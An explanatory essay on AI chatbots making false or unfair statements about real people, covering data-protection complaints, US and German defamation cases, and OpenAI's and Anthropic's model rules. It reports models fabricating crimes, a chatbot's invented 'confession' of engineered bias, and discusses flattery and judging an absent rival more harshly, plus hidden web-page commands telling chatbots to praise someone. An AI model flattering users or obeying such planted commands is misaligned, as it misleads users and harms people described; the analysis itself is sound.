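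The second complaint concerns a much more serious falsehood. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third, and received a 21-year prison sentence. He has never been accused of any crime, but he has three sons, and ChatGPT named his real home town. noyb's *Complaint* (2025) says OpenAI sent him a template reply. It asks the Norwegian regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune its model, and suggests a fine.

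Web search seems to have helped Holmen before any regulator did. Heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reported that ChatGPT had stopped producing the story by the time noyb filed the complaint in March 2025, and that noyb attributed this to the chatbot's new access to the internet. Search can hide a model's tendency to produce such a story without removing it, so the better answer doesn't show that OpenAI corrected the model.

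Norway passed the case to Ireland, although noyb had argued that OpenAI's Dublin office mostly handled sales and had no real control over the model. In late November 2026, 20 months after the filing, noyb still listed the case as pending. Such delays are common in noyb's cases. Its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) counts 460 pending cases and blames regulators for weak enforcement, though noyb, as a party to those cases, is not neutral.

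The main legal dispute is over what counts as a reasonable step when a company can't guarantee a correct answer. OpenAI warns users that its output may be wrong. A task force of European regulators found in 2024 that such warnings help users but don't satisfy the accuracy principle, according to ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can't be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance*. A lawyer at noyb went further, saying that a system which can't produce accurate results must not generate data about individuals. Taken literally, that would stop chatbots from writing about anyone, since even the best make some errors, and people would lose much correct information. The Canadian federal regulator's approach is more workable because it allows some errors if people can get them fixed. But it depends on OpenAI's remedies working, which outsiders can't easily check.

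A company could also argue that an invented statement isn't personal data, in which case these rights wouldn't apply. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, an analysis from October 2026, Jansen says this depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. A user who asks for a comic story in which Jane Doe robs a bank knows that it is fiction, but Holmen asked a plain question and got an answer that read like a news report. A statement can't fall outside personal data just because it is false, since the right to correct inaccurate data would then never apply.

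These rights are much less useful against opinions. OpenAI asks people who request a correction for enough detail to show that a statement is inaccurate. Doe can send a letter from the registrar about her doctorate, or one from the journal confirming that the retraction never happened. But if ChatGPT calls her work "competent but unoriginal", no record can prove otherwise. She could still publish a clear account of what she discovered and hope that models use it.

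## Who is liable when a model states a falsehood about someone?

Suppose a grant committee turns down Jane Doe because a chatbot falsely stated that a journal had retracted one of her papers. Correcting the answer a month later won't get her the grant. To get compensation, she would have to sue for defamation, which covers falsehoods that damage a person's reputation. Courts developed defamation law for people who choose their words, such as newspaper reporters, and are only beginning to apply it to sentences that a model generated and no employee read.

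### What the person has to prove

An American who sues for defamation generally has to prove that the defendant made a false and damaging statement of fact about her, communicated it to someone else, was at fault in doing so, and caused her harm.

Many falsehoods that models produce fail the first part of this test. A wrong birthday or dissertation title seldom makes anyone think less of a person, and an invented prize usually makes them think more of her. An invented retraction or criminal conviction is much more serious. Courts also overlook small errors when the damaging part is true, so if a journal did retract Doe's paper, she can't sue just because a chatbot got the month wrong.

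Lawyers call the second part "publication", and it requires only one reader besides the plaintiff. If Doe types her own name into a chatbot and nobody else sees the reply, it doesn't count as publication. This requirement is harder to meet with chatbots than with newspapers, because each reply goes to one user and may never appear again in the same words.

The fault that a plaintiff must prove depends on whether she is a private person or a public figure. A private person generally has to show negligence, meaning that the defendant didn't take reasonable care. A public figure has to show "actual malice", a standard that the US Supreme Court set in *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964. It means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, regardless of any spite. A public figure must also prove this with "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher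 standard than the usual one in civil cases, where a claim only has to be more likely true than not.

"Limited-purpose" public figures, who have taken a prominent part in one public controversy, fall between the two. Doe would probably count as a private person if a chatbot invented a retraction. But if she had led a national campaign against a fertilizer and the chatbot made a false claim about the campaign, a court might require her to prove actual malice. The actual malice rule looks secure for now. According to Techdirt's *actual malice*, a collection of posts, the Supreme Court declined in mid-2026 to hear Alan Dershowitz's case against CNN, which could have given the Court a chance to overturn the rule.

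States differ on what harm a plaintiff must prove. Delaware doesn't require proof of a specific loss for certain kinds of accusation, a doctrine called defamation per se. Tennessee requires proof of actual harm but accepts humiliation or emotional distress, as Judge Adams explained in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). A private person who can't point to a lost contract may therefore still have a claim.

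### Who wrote the sentence?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a lie about Doe on a social network, she can sue the user but generally not the network. But no user or website supplied the invented retraction. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), the law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer discuss why Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content.

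Google based its motion to dismiss the Starbuck case on damages, publication and actual malice, not on Section 230. It also assumed, for the purposes of the motion, that a model's output can be defamatory. The ruling therefore doesn't settle the question of liability.

Liability may depend on where the falsehood came from. If a model accurately quotes a falsehood from someone's website, the company behind the model can argue that the website's owner provided it. That argument is much weaker if the model made up the falsehood or distorted its source. In *Murray v. Alphabet*, a Utah man is suing over an AI Overview that allegedly linked him to sex crimes. According to Reason's *Large Libel Models Strike Again?*, he alleges that the accusations appear only in the overview and that Google's system composed them.

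Doe could also sue people other than the company. Someone who posts a lie about Doe for chatbots to find is responsible for that post, and a journalist who prints a chatbot's invention is responsible for the article. Plaintiffs sue the companies partly because there may be no one else to sue when a model invents something.

### Most of the cases are at an early stage

Volokh, who has followed these lawsuits since 2023, had counted nine such claims in US courts by June 2026 (*Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits*, The Volokh Conspiracy). What each one has established depends on how far it has got. A complaint contains only allegations. If the defendant moves to dismiss it, the judge assumes that the allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim. If the case survives, the two sides exchange evidence, which is called discovery. On summary judgment, the judge decides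 whether that evidence leaves a factual dispute that needs a trial.

| Case | What the model allegedly stated | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | A lawsuit accused a radio host of embezzlement | Summary judgment for OpenAI, May 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Meta | An activist took part in the 2021 attack on the US Capitol | Settled |
| Starbuck v. Google | The same activist had a record of sexual assault and other crimes | Motion to dismiss denied, July 2026 |
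| Keene v. Google | An author was serving a life sentence for murder | Part of the case allowed to proceed, September 2026; complaint amended, October 2026 |
| LTL LED v. Google | Minnesota's attorney general had sued a company | Sent back to state court |
| Murray v. Alphabet | A Utah man faced allegations of sex crimes | Moved to federal court, May 2026 |
| Grybniak's suits against Google and X | A federal court had found that a businessman committed fraud | Complaints filed |

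Only *Walters* ended in a judgment on the evidence. Starbuck sued Meta about six months before he sued Google and later dropped the Meta case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). A settlement does not give other courts a ruling on who was right.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* (February 2026) described the early results as favouring AI developers. Since then, Google has failed to get Starbuck's suit dismissed and has got only part of Keene's dismissed. Both plaintiffs can now seek evidence that only Google has, though neither ruling means that Google defamed anyone.

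### Would a reader take it as fact?

Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI after the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a legal document. The summary falsely described Walters as accused of embezzling funds. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025. Daily Journal's *AI defamation suits test anti-SLAPP shields and speaker rights* sets out the court's three grounds.

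The first was that no reasonable reader in Riehl's position could have taken the summary as fact. He had received "flat-out fictional responses" from ChatGPT before, had agreed to terms that warned of incorrect output, and had seen several other warnings. ChatGPT had also responded that it couldn't provide what he wanted. Riehl testified that he didn't believe the accusation at first, and he confirmed within 90 minutes that it was false, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*.

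The second ground was fault. The court treated Walters as a limited-purpose public figure and found no actual malice. It also found that he hadn't proved negligence, since he offered no testimony, documents or expert report, while OpenAI had evidence of its efforts to reduce hallucinations and of its warnings to users. The third ground was that Walters had no damages to recover, because he conceded that the summary hadn't harmed him.

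A plaintiff has to prove every element, so any one of these grounds would have defeated the claim. This makes *Walters* a weak guide to other cases. Riehl had received more warnings than most readers would, and the finding on negligence shows only that Walters brought no evidence of it. A plaintiff with an expert witness and a reader who believed the chatbot could do better. Riehl's private disbelief might also matter less elsewhere. In Delaware, as Adams pointed out, a plaintiff doesn't have to show that the recipient believed the statement.

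James Keene's lawsuit concerns Google's AI Overviews, which readers see without using a chatbot. Keene, an author and television producer, pleaded guilty in 1997 to conspiracy to distribute drugs. He helped the FBI gather evidence in prison against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer, in exchange for a pardon. He later wrote a memoir that became the Apple TV series *Black Bird*. Keene alleges that AI Overviews stated in May and June 2025 that he was serving a life sentence without parole, in one case for murdering three women. Hall is serving a life sentence, so the model may have attributed Hall's sentence to Keene.

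In September 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin of the federal court in northern Illinois let Keene sue over three of the four overviews, but not the fourth, which stated that Keene had a drug trafficking conviction. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) quotes much of the ruling.

Google argued that its overviews carry a warning that they "may include mistakes". Keene replied that his lawyer had run test searches and seen no warning. Durkin couldn't resolve that dispute on a motion to dismiss, so he left the disclaimer out of his analysis. Google also argued that users could have checked the Wikipedia page each overview linked to, which contained none of the false statements. Durkin answered that many ordinary users would have no reason to check. In his view, a citation makes a statement look more like a summary of verifiable facts.

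Durkin distinguished *Walters* by the user's purpose. Riehl had asked an AI to produce a piece of work and had received many signs that it was unreliable, whereas someone who types "Jimmy Keene net worth" into Google wants a fact. On this reasoning, the same false sentence could be defamatory above a page of search results but not in a chatbot's reply to a wary journalist. The distinction is getting harder to draw because many chatbots now search the web and cite pages too.

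Volokh argues that a warning shouldn't prevent liability even if users take it seriously. In his 2023 article *Large Libel Models?*, quoted in the UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025), he compares AI programs to rumour and gossip, which people know to be unreliable but which can still do serious damage and lead to a successful lawsuit. The comparison is persuasive because a grant committee may prefer another candidate even if it isn't certain that Doe's paper was retracted. A disclaimer that covers every answer also doesn't help the committee tell which answer is wrong.

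The disclaimer defence should also weaken as models improve. OpenAI warned when it published GPT-4 that hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because users learn to trust them. One of Volokh's posts, listed in Reason's *Large Libel Models*, quotes this warning. In OpenAI's test of GPT-5 with web access, about 1% of the claims in biographies were false. At that rate, it is hard to argue that no reasonable reader would believe the true claims, or that a reader could pick out the false ones.

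### Can a company be at fault for a sentence nobody wrote?

Robby Starbuck, an American activist who campaigns against companies' diversity programmes, is suing Google over 22 statements that its AI products allegedly made between 14 August and 17 October 2025. Starbuck says they included claims that he had committed sexual assault, had a criminal record, and had harassed an ex-wife who does not exist. Google doesn't contend that any of the statements are true.

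Both sides agreed, for the purposes of Google's motion, that Starbuck is a public figure, so he has to prove actual malice. When the defendant is an organization, the plaintiff must show that the people responsible for publishing the statement knew it was false or were reckless about its truth. Those people are usually the reporter and the editor at a newspaper, but no one at Google wrote or approved the sentences about Starbuck.

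Starbuck's most unusual claim is that Google built its AI to defame him. His evidence is the AI's own statements. He alleges that it admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people with whom Google's executives disagree politically, and to giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users.

Google objected that Starbuck can't accuse its AI of constantly inventing things and then rely on the AI's statements. Adams declined to rule out the admissions because, on a motion to dismiss, she had to draw every reasonable inference in Starbuck's favour, and she thought the AI might be able to examine its own design and report on it accurately. She acknowledged that the theory was sensational and said the parties could test it in discovery.

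Outside the narrow question that Adams had to decide, these admissions are very weak evidence. A chatbot ordinarily has no access to its company's usage records or its engineers' intentions, so if someone asks how many people have read a falsehood, it may invent a precise number. Leading questions can also produce a confession, and Google says this happened. A company could in principle train a model to disparage its critics, but emails, training instructions and tests would be much better evidence of that than a chatbot's admission.

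The user count also mattered for publication, because Starbuck can't sue over a statement that only he saw. *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit* (Brittain, 2025) reported that Google told the court Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to produce the statements and had failed to name anyone they misled. Adams inferred from the alleged 2.8 million users that other people had seen at least some of the 22 statements. Starbuck had also alleged that his children and colleagues received them, and that two strangers had approached him in 2025 about things Google's AI had told them. He doesn't have to name those two yet, but his lawyer acknowledged that finding them could be a problem later.

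Adams also noted Starbuck's allegation that the AI made up sources. Courts have treated fabrication as evidence of actual malice. That makes more sense for a reporter, who knows whether an interview took place, than for a model, whose invented citations are weak evidence of what any employee at the company knew.

The ruling is a limited victory for Starbuck. Delaware judges require only that a claim be possible, a somewhat easier standard to meet than the plausibility federal judges require. At trial, he would need clear and convincing evidence about particular people at Google.

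### What changes after a complaint

Starbuck's stronger argument is that he told Google about the problem. In December 2023 he posted on X that Bard, the chatbot Google later merged into Gemini, was spreading falsehoods about him. A Google employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024 she told him that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. In 2025 he wrote to Google, whose legal department received his letters on 31 July and 12 August. All 22 statements came after the second letter, the first of them two days later.

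Notice that a statement is false matters because it could give people at the company the knowledge that would otherwise be missing. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a court might find actual malice on Google's part if its executives and lawyers knew the statements were false and Google kept publishing them, whatever the model "knew". Adams's test is a little stricter because it requires the people responsible for the output to have that knowledge, but she wasn't convinced that a legal department falls outside that group.

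Whether the letters show what Google knew depends on what they said, and Adams had not seen them. She thought they might have identified the same 22 statements. If they complained only that Gemini linked Starbuck to the Capitol riot, they would do little to show that anyone at Google knew a later story about a shooting was false, because a model can keep producing new falsehoods about the same person.

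Keene's case may provide a cleaner test. He complained to Google on 27 and 31 May 2025 and again after 27 June, and alleges that Google apologized each time and blamed an AI error. *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that he filed an amended complaint on 14 October 2026, alleging that the false statements continued until late September. One of the original overviews stated that he was serving a life sentence without parole in Butner, North Carolina. According to the new complaint, another overview repeated this on 15 June 2026, almost a year after he had complained about it.

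If Keene can prove this, Google can't easily argue that it didn't expect the second statement. The other new statements, which include descriptions of Keene as a "former drug-dealing kingpin" and a "successful drug/gun dealer", are less clear-cut. Keene denies both descriptions and says he never sold guns, but he did plead guilty to a drug conspiracy, so Google can argue that part of what it published was true. Keene also has to prove actual malice, because the court treats him as a limited-purpose public figure, according to Bot Mutiny. In his complaint, Keene asks for at least $2.5 million on the first page and at least "$250.000.000" later, without explaining the difference.

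Liability after notice is attractive because a company can't check every sentence in advance, but it can respond to a complaint about a specific one. Even if it can't repair the model, it can filter the answer. The risk is that companies will block too much. Someone with a real conviction could complain that the model invented it, and blocking all mention of it would be cheaper for the company than investigating. A fair rule would therefore require some evidence from the person complaining, such as a letter from the journal that supposedly retracted Doe's paper.

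### How careful does a company have to be with private people?

A private person can argue that the company was careless in how it built or ran the system, without proving that anyone knew the statement was false. Whether the company was careless is probably the most important question for ordinary people, but the best-known rulings barely address it because Walters, Starbuck and Keene are all public figures of some kind.

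American courts often explain negligence with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. A defendant is careless if it skips a precaution for which

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the harm. In an invented example, a company could have its system look for a reliable source before it accuses a named person of a crime, at a cost of 2 cents per accusation. If one accusation in 1,000 would otherwise be false, and a false one does $500 of harm on average, the expected harm is 50 cents. Even if the search catches only half of the errors, it prevents 25 cents of harm for 2 cents, and a company that doesn't bother looks careless. The same search would not be worthwhile for birthdays if a wrong one does 10 cents of harm.

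Courts don't have numbers this exact. Harm to a reputation is hard to price, and B should include the loss of true and useful statements that a cautious system would withhold. But the formula shows why a company can't answer every claim by pointing out that all models make mistakes. What matters is whether a particular precaution would have prevented this kind of mistake without an unreasonable burden.

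Walters argued that OpenAI was at fault because it marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it could hallucinate. The court wanted evidence that someone at OpenAI could have known that this particular output would probably be false. If knowing that a model sometimes errs were enough for liability, a company would be liable for every damaging error, no matter how careful it had been. That would be strict liability, which would compensate more victims but also give companies a strong reason to stop their models from discussing people at all.

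### Mixed-up people and overstated records

Some harmful answers draw on real sources. *Battle v. Microsoft* concerned output that merged two unrelated documents about people with similar names. Each document could be accurate, as with the two Dick Hanleys, but a court looks at what the whole passage would lead a reader to believe about the plaintiff.

Sergii Grybniak alleges in two lawsuits that Google's AI and xAI's Grok reported that a federal court had held him responsible for fraud, and continued to do so after he told the companies about the error. The alleged statements exaggerate a real record. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had accused him of fraud and of selling unregistered securities. A court found that he had broken the registration rules but left the fraud allegations for trial. He then settled without admitting or denying them and paid a $100,000 penalty.

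The Volokh Conspiracy notes that people often bring this kind of claim against newspapers. Grok allegedly attributed the finding of fraud, in effect, to "the SEC and a federal court ruling", and only the part about the court appears to be wrong. That error matters because an accusation by a regulator is not a finding by a judge. But Grybniak will probably have more trouble than Keene showing how much harm the false part did, since a reader who learned only the truth would still know that the SEC had accused him of fraud.

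Businesses sometimes find it easier to prove harm. In *LTL LED v. Google*, the Minnesota company Wolf River Electric alleges that an AI Overview invented a lawsuit against it by the state's attorney general. The UK Human Rights Blog cites terminated customer contracts as a loss the company can quantify. Four of the company's officers are also suing because some overviews named them, according to Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models*. Each officer has to show personal harm from the statements and can't simply claim the company's losses, which is closer to what Doe would face.

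### Germany treats the overview as Google's own statement

On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop making false claims about two publishers, Verlagshaus24 and its subsidiary GeraMond. Google's autocomplete suggested searching for either name with the word "scam". When users did, an AI Overview answered yes and described dubious business practices such as subscription traps. The model had confused the publishers with other companies, according to *Google found responsible for AI-generated search results*.

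German law distinguishes between a party that makes a statement and one that only helps to spread it. A conventional search engine belongs to the second group, so it becomes liable only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno explains why the court put Google's AI Overviews in the first group. An overview restructures its sources into a new account and can contain claims that appear in none of them. Google also introduced the system and controls its algorithms, so the court treated the overviews as Google's own content.

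German courts have spared search engines a broad duty to monitor their results because people need search engines to use the internet. The Munich court also declined to extend this leniency to Google's AI Overviews, reasoning that people don't need them to navigate the web because the links already make that possible. It rejected the argument that users should check the answer themselves. ASIS International reports that the court considered a disclaimer insufficient.

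This differs from the American cases in both the result and what the plaintiffs had to prove. A German court can order someone to stop making a false statement without finding that they were careless, but it normally has to find fault before awarding damages. So the publishers didn't have to show what anyone at Google knew, and because the court treated the statement as Google's own, their claim didn't depend on an earlier complaint. They won an order to stop, but no compensation for lost customers.

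The ruling is also preliminary. UTS (2026), an Australian university, stresses that the court issued a temporary injunction. Google said it would appeal, and MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reported the challenge in June.

Other German courts have reached similar conclusions under different laws. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court accepted in principle that a company could be liable for an AI Overview under competition law, and a Hamburg court applied personality rights to a falsehood a chatbot had made up. In May 2026, a higher court in Hamm based a similar duty on unfair-competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. German procedure doesn't allow such appeals in temporary-injunction cases like the Munich one, so the Hamm case will probably lead to a national ruling first.

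Only some of these rulings help individuals. The competition rules behind the Frankfurt and Hamm decisions protect businesses and fair trading, so Doe couldn't use them to defend her reputation as a scientist. The Munich court's reasoning about who made the statement would also apply to an overview that accused her of faking data. The Hamburg decision may be even more useful to her, because personality rights protect a person's dignity and reputation whether or not she runs a business. A private person in Germany may therefore get a false answer stopped more easily than an American can, though she would still have to pay for a lawyer.

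Courts elsewhere have provided less guidance. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac dropped his suit against Google, so it won't produce a ruling. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT falsely described as a murderer, filed a data protection complaint instead of a defamation suit.

### Unfair opinions are mostly legal

Defamation law covers false statements of fact, and a court cannot establish whether a pure opinion is true or false. If a chatbot calls Doe's work "derivative", a judge would have to decide how original soil chemistry ought to be before deciding whether the word was false. Courts avoid such questions partly because they are bad at answering them and partly because people need to be free to criticize one another's work, and reviewers would be less honest if scientists could sue over every harsh review.

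The US Supreme Court held in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990) that an opinion can be defamatory if it implies a false assertion of fact. "In my opinion, Doe faked her phosphorus data" could therefore be defamatory if she didn't, because an investigation could confirm or refute the accusation. In the Munich case, "dubious" was a judgment, but the overview supported it with specific practices of other companies.

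A model's explanation of its verdict can matter more for liability than the verdict itself. "Doe is not a leading soil chemist" is an opinion, but if the model adds "because a journal retracted her main paper" and no journal did, it has stated a falsehood that could support a lawsuit. Models that give reasons expose their makers to more claims than models that only give scores, although the reasons also let someone like Doe discover the error.

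Most of the unfair treatment that researchers have measured involves no false statement about the person. A model can rate a woman's paper lower because she works at a little-known university, leave her off a list of experts, write more warmly about a rival politician, or side with whoever is complaining about her, all without saying anything false about her. If an employer acts on such a rating, discrimination law may apply in some cases, but she would first have to learn that the model had rated her. A false compliment usually creates no liability either. If a chatbot wrongly calls Doe's rival "the most respected soil chemist in the country" and he gets her grant, the falsehood has cost her money, but it was not about her and did not damage her reputation.

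## What do AI companies tell their models to do?

Several AI companies publish rules for how their models should behave, and some of these rules cover what a model may write about people. Two of the most detailed sets are OpenAI's Model Spec, first released in May 2024, and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026. Companies use these rules in post-training, for example by grading sample replies against them, so that the model tends to follow them. The model doesn't usually look them up while it answers.

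OpenAI revised its Spec twice in the second half of 2026. The August version, described in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, changed how models should handle questions with false premises. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, the October version reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts and judged them similar in philosophy and practice, so the earlier versions are still a fair guide to most of the rules.

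*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also contrasts OpenAI's reliance on rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on Claude's character. OpenAI mostly specifies what a model should do with particular kinds of requests. Anthropic sets a few fixed limits, but otherwise describes how an honest and considerate agent would think and leaves more to Claude's judgment. Rules make a model's answer to a question about Jane Doe easier to predict, while judgment may work better on unforeseen questions.

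### Who can change a rule?

In the October 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) gave every instruction one of five levels of authority, with higher levels overriding lower ones. Mowshowitz found this ranking essentially unchanged a year later.

| Level | Who can override it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody, within a conversation | Don't give out private information about a person |
| System | OpenAI | Rules that depend on the product or the user's age |
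| Developer | OpenAI | A recruiting app's instruction to discuss only job applicants |
| User | Developers and users, if they do so explicitly | Be objective; don't lie |
| Guideline | Developers and users, even by implication | Don't swear |

According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, the spec places objectivity and truthfulness at the user level. This means a user can ask for the harshest possible case against Doe's work, or for a speech that exaggerates her achievements, and the model should normally help. A developer can also build an app that praises every CV it receives.

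OpenAI gives developers this freedom partly because it expects them to lose customers if they restrict users too much. That argument is somewhat convincing for users, who can switch to another app. It doesn't apply to Doe if an app describes her, since she isn't its customer and may not know it exists.

OpenAI makes stronger promises for its own products. It commits that personalization in ChatGPT will not override any principle above the guideline level, so a setting that makes the chatbot warmer shouldn't make it less truthful. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI also promises not to use system messages to compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. An xAI employee did something similar to Grok in 2025 by changing its instructions about sources critical of Elon Musk. OpenAI encourages outside developers to follow its principles for ChatGPT but doesn't require them to.

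Anthropic's constitution lets developers restrict what Claude discusses or give it another name and personality, but developers may not have Claude give users false information that could deceive them. The constitution also lets users change some of Claude's habits, for example by asking for blunt or harsh feedback.

Web pages rank below all of these instructions. Under OpenAI's rules, a model should ignore commands in pages it fetches unless someone with authority has told it to follow them. So a hidden line on Doe's website telling chatbots to call her a genius has no authority. But the rule covers only commands, and a page can also mislead a model with false claims. The BBC journalist who invented a hot dog contest misled models just by stating that he had won it.

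### Damaging statements and private lives

The overview of OpenAI's October 2025 Spec gives "inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person" as an example of an execution error, in which the model understands the task but carries it out badly. To reduce the harm from such errors, OpenAI wants its models to try to avoid them, express uncertainty, and give users what they need to decide for themselves. The category makes sense for most of the false accusations that have reached the courts, because the users had usually asked an innocent question.

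According to Mowshowitz, the October 2026 version puts execution errors and misaligned goals in one category, failures that originate with the model, though he would have kept them separate. The distinction is useful for judgments of people, because better checking can address a model that gets a retraction wrong, but one that disparages its maker's critics needs different training.

A rule against lying doesn't prevent most fabrications, because lying means stating something one believes is false, and a model that invents a degree for Doe may have no internal sign that the degree is wrong. Claude can make such a mistake while obeying the near-absolute ban on lying in Anthropic's constitution. The rules about uncertainty matter more. Honesty in OpenAI's new Model Spec includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec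 Around Five Core Values* (2026). Anthropic likewise wants Claude to express exactly as much confidence as it has, though neither rule can help when the model is confident and wrong.

In August 2026, OpenAI clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Questions with such premises are a common way for users to draw out a falsehood by accident. For example, "Why did the journal retract Jane Doe's paper?" assumes a retraction. If there was none, a model that simply answers has to invent a reason. A good reply would state that the model found no retraction and name the places it searched. It shouldn't declare that no retraction exists, since the search may have missed one.

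Other damaging statements are true but private. OpenAI's October 2025 Spec bars models from giving out private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available somewhere online. For public figures, a model may share what is already common knowledge and unlikely to cause harm. For example, it can give a public official's office phone number but not a personal one. This is a root rule, so a user can't switch it off by claiming to be a journalist. Mowshowitz reports that the new version puts more emphasis on the exposure of private information as a reason for having root rules. Anthropic instead lists privacy among the values that Claude should weigh against others, such as access to information.

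These rules depend more on whether the information is private than on whether the person is a public figure. Doe's papers are public even though she isn't famous, and her medical history would stay private even if she won a Nobel Prize. The rules also protect her only from exposure, so a model could wrongly or unfairly call her published work "unoriginal" without breaking them, because that reveals nothing private.

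Other companies' documents give these matters different weight. In its 2025 guidelines for the Gemini app, Google told the model to avoid inaccuracies that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances, a list that doesn't mention reputation. Internal Meta guidelines, which Reuters described in August 2025, let the company's chatbot write a false article about the health of a living member of the British royal family as long as it added that the claim was untrue. Such a disclaimer is much clearer than a general warning about mistakes, but someone can copy the text without it. xAI has published Grok's system prompts since May 2025. Microsoft released its own rulebook in September 2026, as Constantin notes.

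### Opinions of other people, and feedback to the user

Under OpenAI's October 2026 Spec, a model can take a side when a user asks it to, but should otherwise approach questions objectively. If a user asks who Doe is, the model should describe her work without judging it, but it may give its opinion if the user asks whether the work is any good. The user or developer can change this default.

Anthropic's constitution gives Claude more room to stay silent. Claude should not tell even white lies, such as claiming to love an unwelcome gift, but it may decline to share an opinion. On contested political questions, Anthropic wants Claude by default to be as reserved as a professional who serves the public, so Claude can decline to say whether a senator is a good politician. It can't avoid the question by pretending that all views of her are equally well supported, because the constitution rules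 out false balance where the evidence is clear.

OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid flattery. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* asked models to give critical feedback where appropriate. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec tells models to act as a firm sounding board when users ask for criticism of their work, not as "a sponge that doles out praise". According to Constantin, the newest version also rules out telling people what the model thinks they want to hear. Anthropic wants Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". Claude may choose what to emphasise and put it kindly, as long as the overall impression is accurate.

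These rules concern the user's own work and views. They don't directly address whether the model holds Doe and a rival to the same standard, which is what matters most to someone outside the conversation. A model could give Doe fairly honest criticism and still be harsher about a rival with the same record.

### A thin record and a rival's

In an invented case, a soil chemist named Jane Doe pastes her publication list into a chatbot and asks for a frank view. She has published five papers in eight years, none in the last three. She then asks what the model thinks of Richard Roe, another soil chemist who has applied for the same post. Roe has published six papers in nine years. Their publication rates are nearly equal, at about 0.63 papers a year for Doe and 0.67 for Roe.

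A flattering reply would call Doe's record "focused and selective". In an honest one, Claude could begin with her best paper, but would also tell her that five papers are few for a senior research post and that a committee will ask about the last three years. Anthropic's rule lets Claude say this gently, but leaving out the gap would break the rule, because Doe would come away with a false impression even if every sentence were true.

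The new Spec also distinguishes what a user wants now from what she would want after thinking about it. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". Doe may want comfort after a rejection, but she would probably rather hear about the gap from a chatbot than from the committee. The same passage warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. The model should therefore point out the gap and let her decide whether to apply.

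The question about Roe differs from the one about Doe in several ways. Doe supplied her own list, but the model has to find Roe's papers and may miss some or include someone else's. Roe hasn't asked for an assessment and can't correct it. Doe would also be pleased to hear that Roe's record is as thin as hers.

Neither company's rules forbid an answer, since the papers are public. OpenAI's default favors giving one because Doe asked. Claude could give one or openly decline. But if a model compares Doe and Roe, it should draw the same conclusion from five papers in eight years as from six in nine. A model that calls Doe "selective" and Roe "unproductive" has told Doe what she wants to hear, even though it has stated no false fact about either of them.

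Doe's request for frankness also counts for less in the second answer. She can accept blunt language about herself, because she is the one it may hurt, but she can't accept it on Roe's behalf. A careful model would describe his record in neutral terms, say which databases it had checked, and mention that a publication count doesn't measure quality. As Newsroom America describes it, OpenAI's new value of care supports this approach because it covers the circumstances of everyone affected, which would include Roe.

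If Doe complained last month that Roe had taken credit for her idea, a chatbot with memory may still have a note of it. According to Mowshowitz, the October 2026 Spec tells models to use such context without overgeneralizing from it or giving away private information, and to work it in silently or naturally where possible. Using a note silently is convenient when it records that Doe works on phosphorus, but it is a bad idea when the note is an accusation, because Doe would take the chatbot's judgment of Roe for an independent opinion when it was partly based on her own complaint.

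Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new Spec is that many of its new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The case of Doe and Roe is difficult because being candid with the user, being fair to an absent person and respecting the user's wishes would each lead to a slightly different reply.

### Should a model keep its opinion of people to itself?

The first argument for reticence is that models make mistakes when they judge people. They have little information about most people, can confuse those who share a name, and respond to signs of status unrelated to the person's work. A verdict combines these errors in a form that is hard to check.

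A verdict can also do harm that the person can't repair. Doe could answer a bad journal review because she can see it and knows who wrote it, but she will probably never see a chatbot's reply to a member of a hiring committee.

Scale makes both problems worse. If a human critic undervalues Doe, other critics may disagree. But if five committee members each ask the same chatbot about her, they may mistake five similar answers from one source for independent agreement. A popular model that slightly favors people at famous universities could affect thousands of careers in the same direction, which no single reviewer could do.

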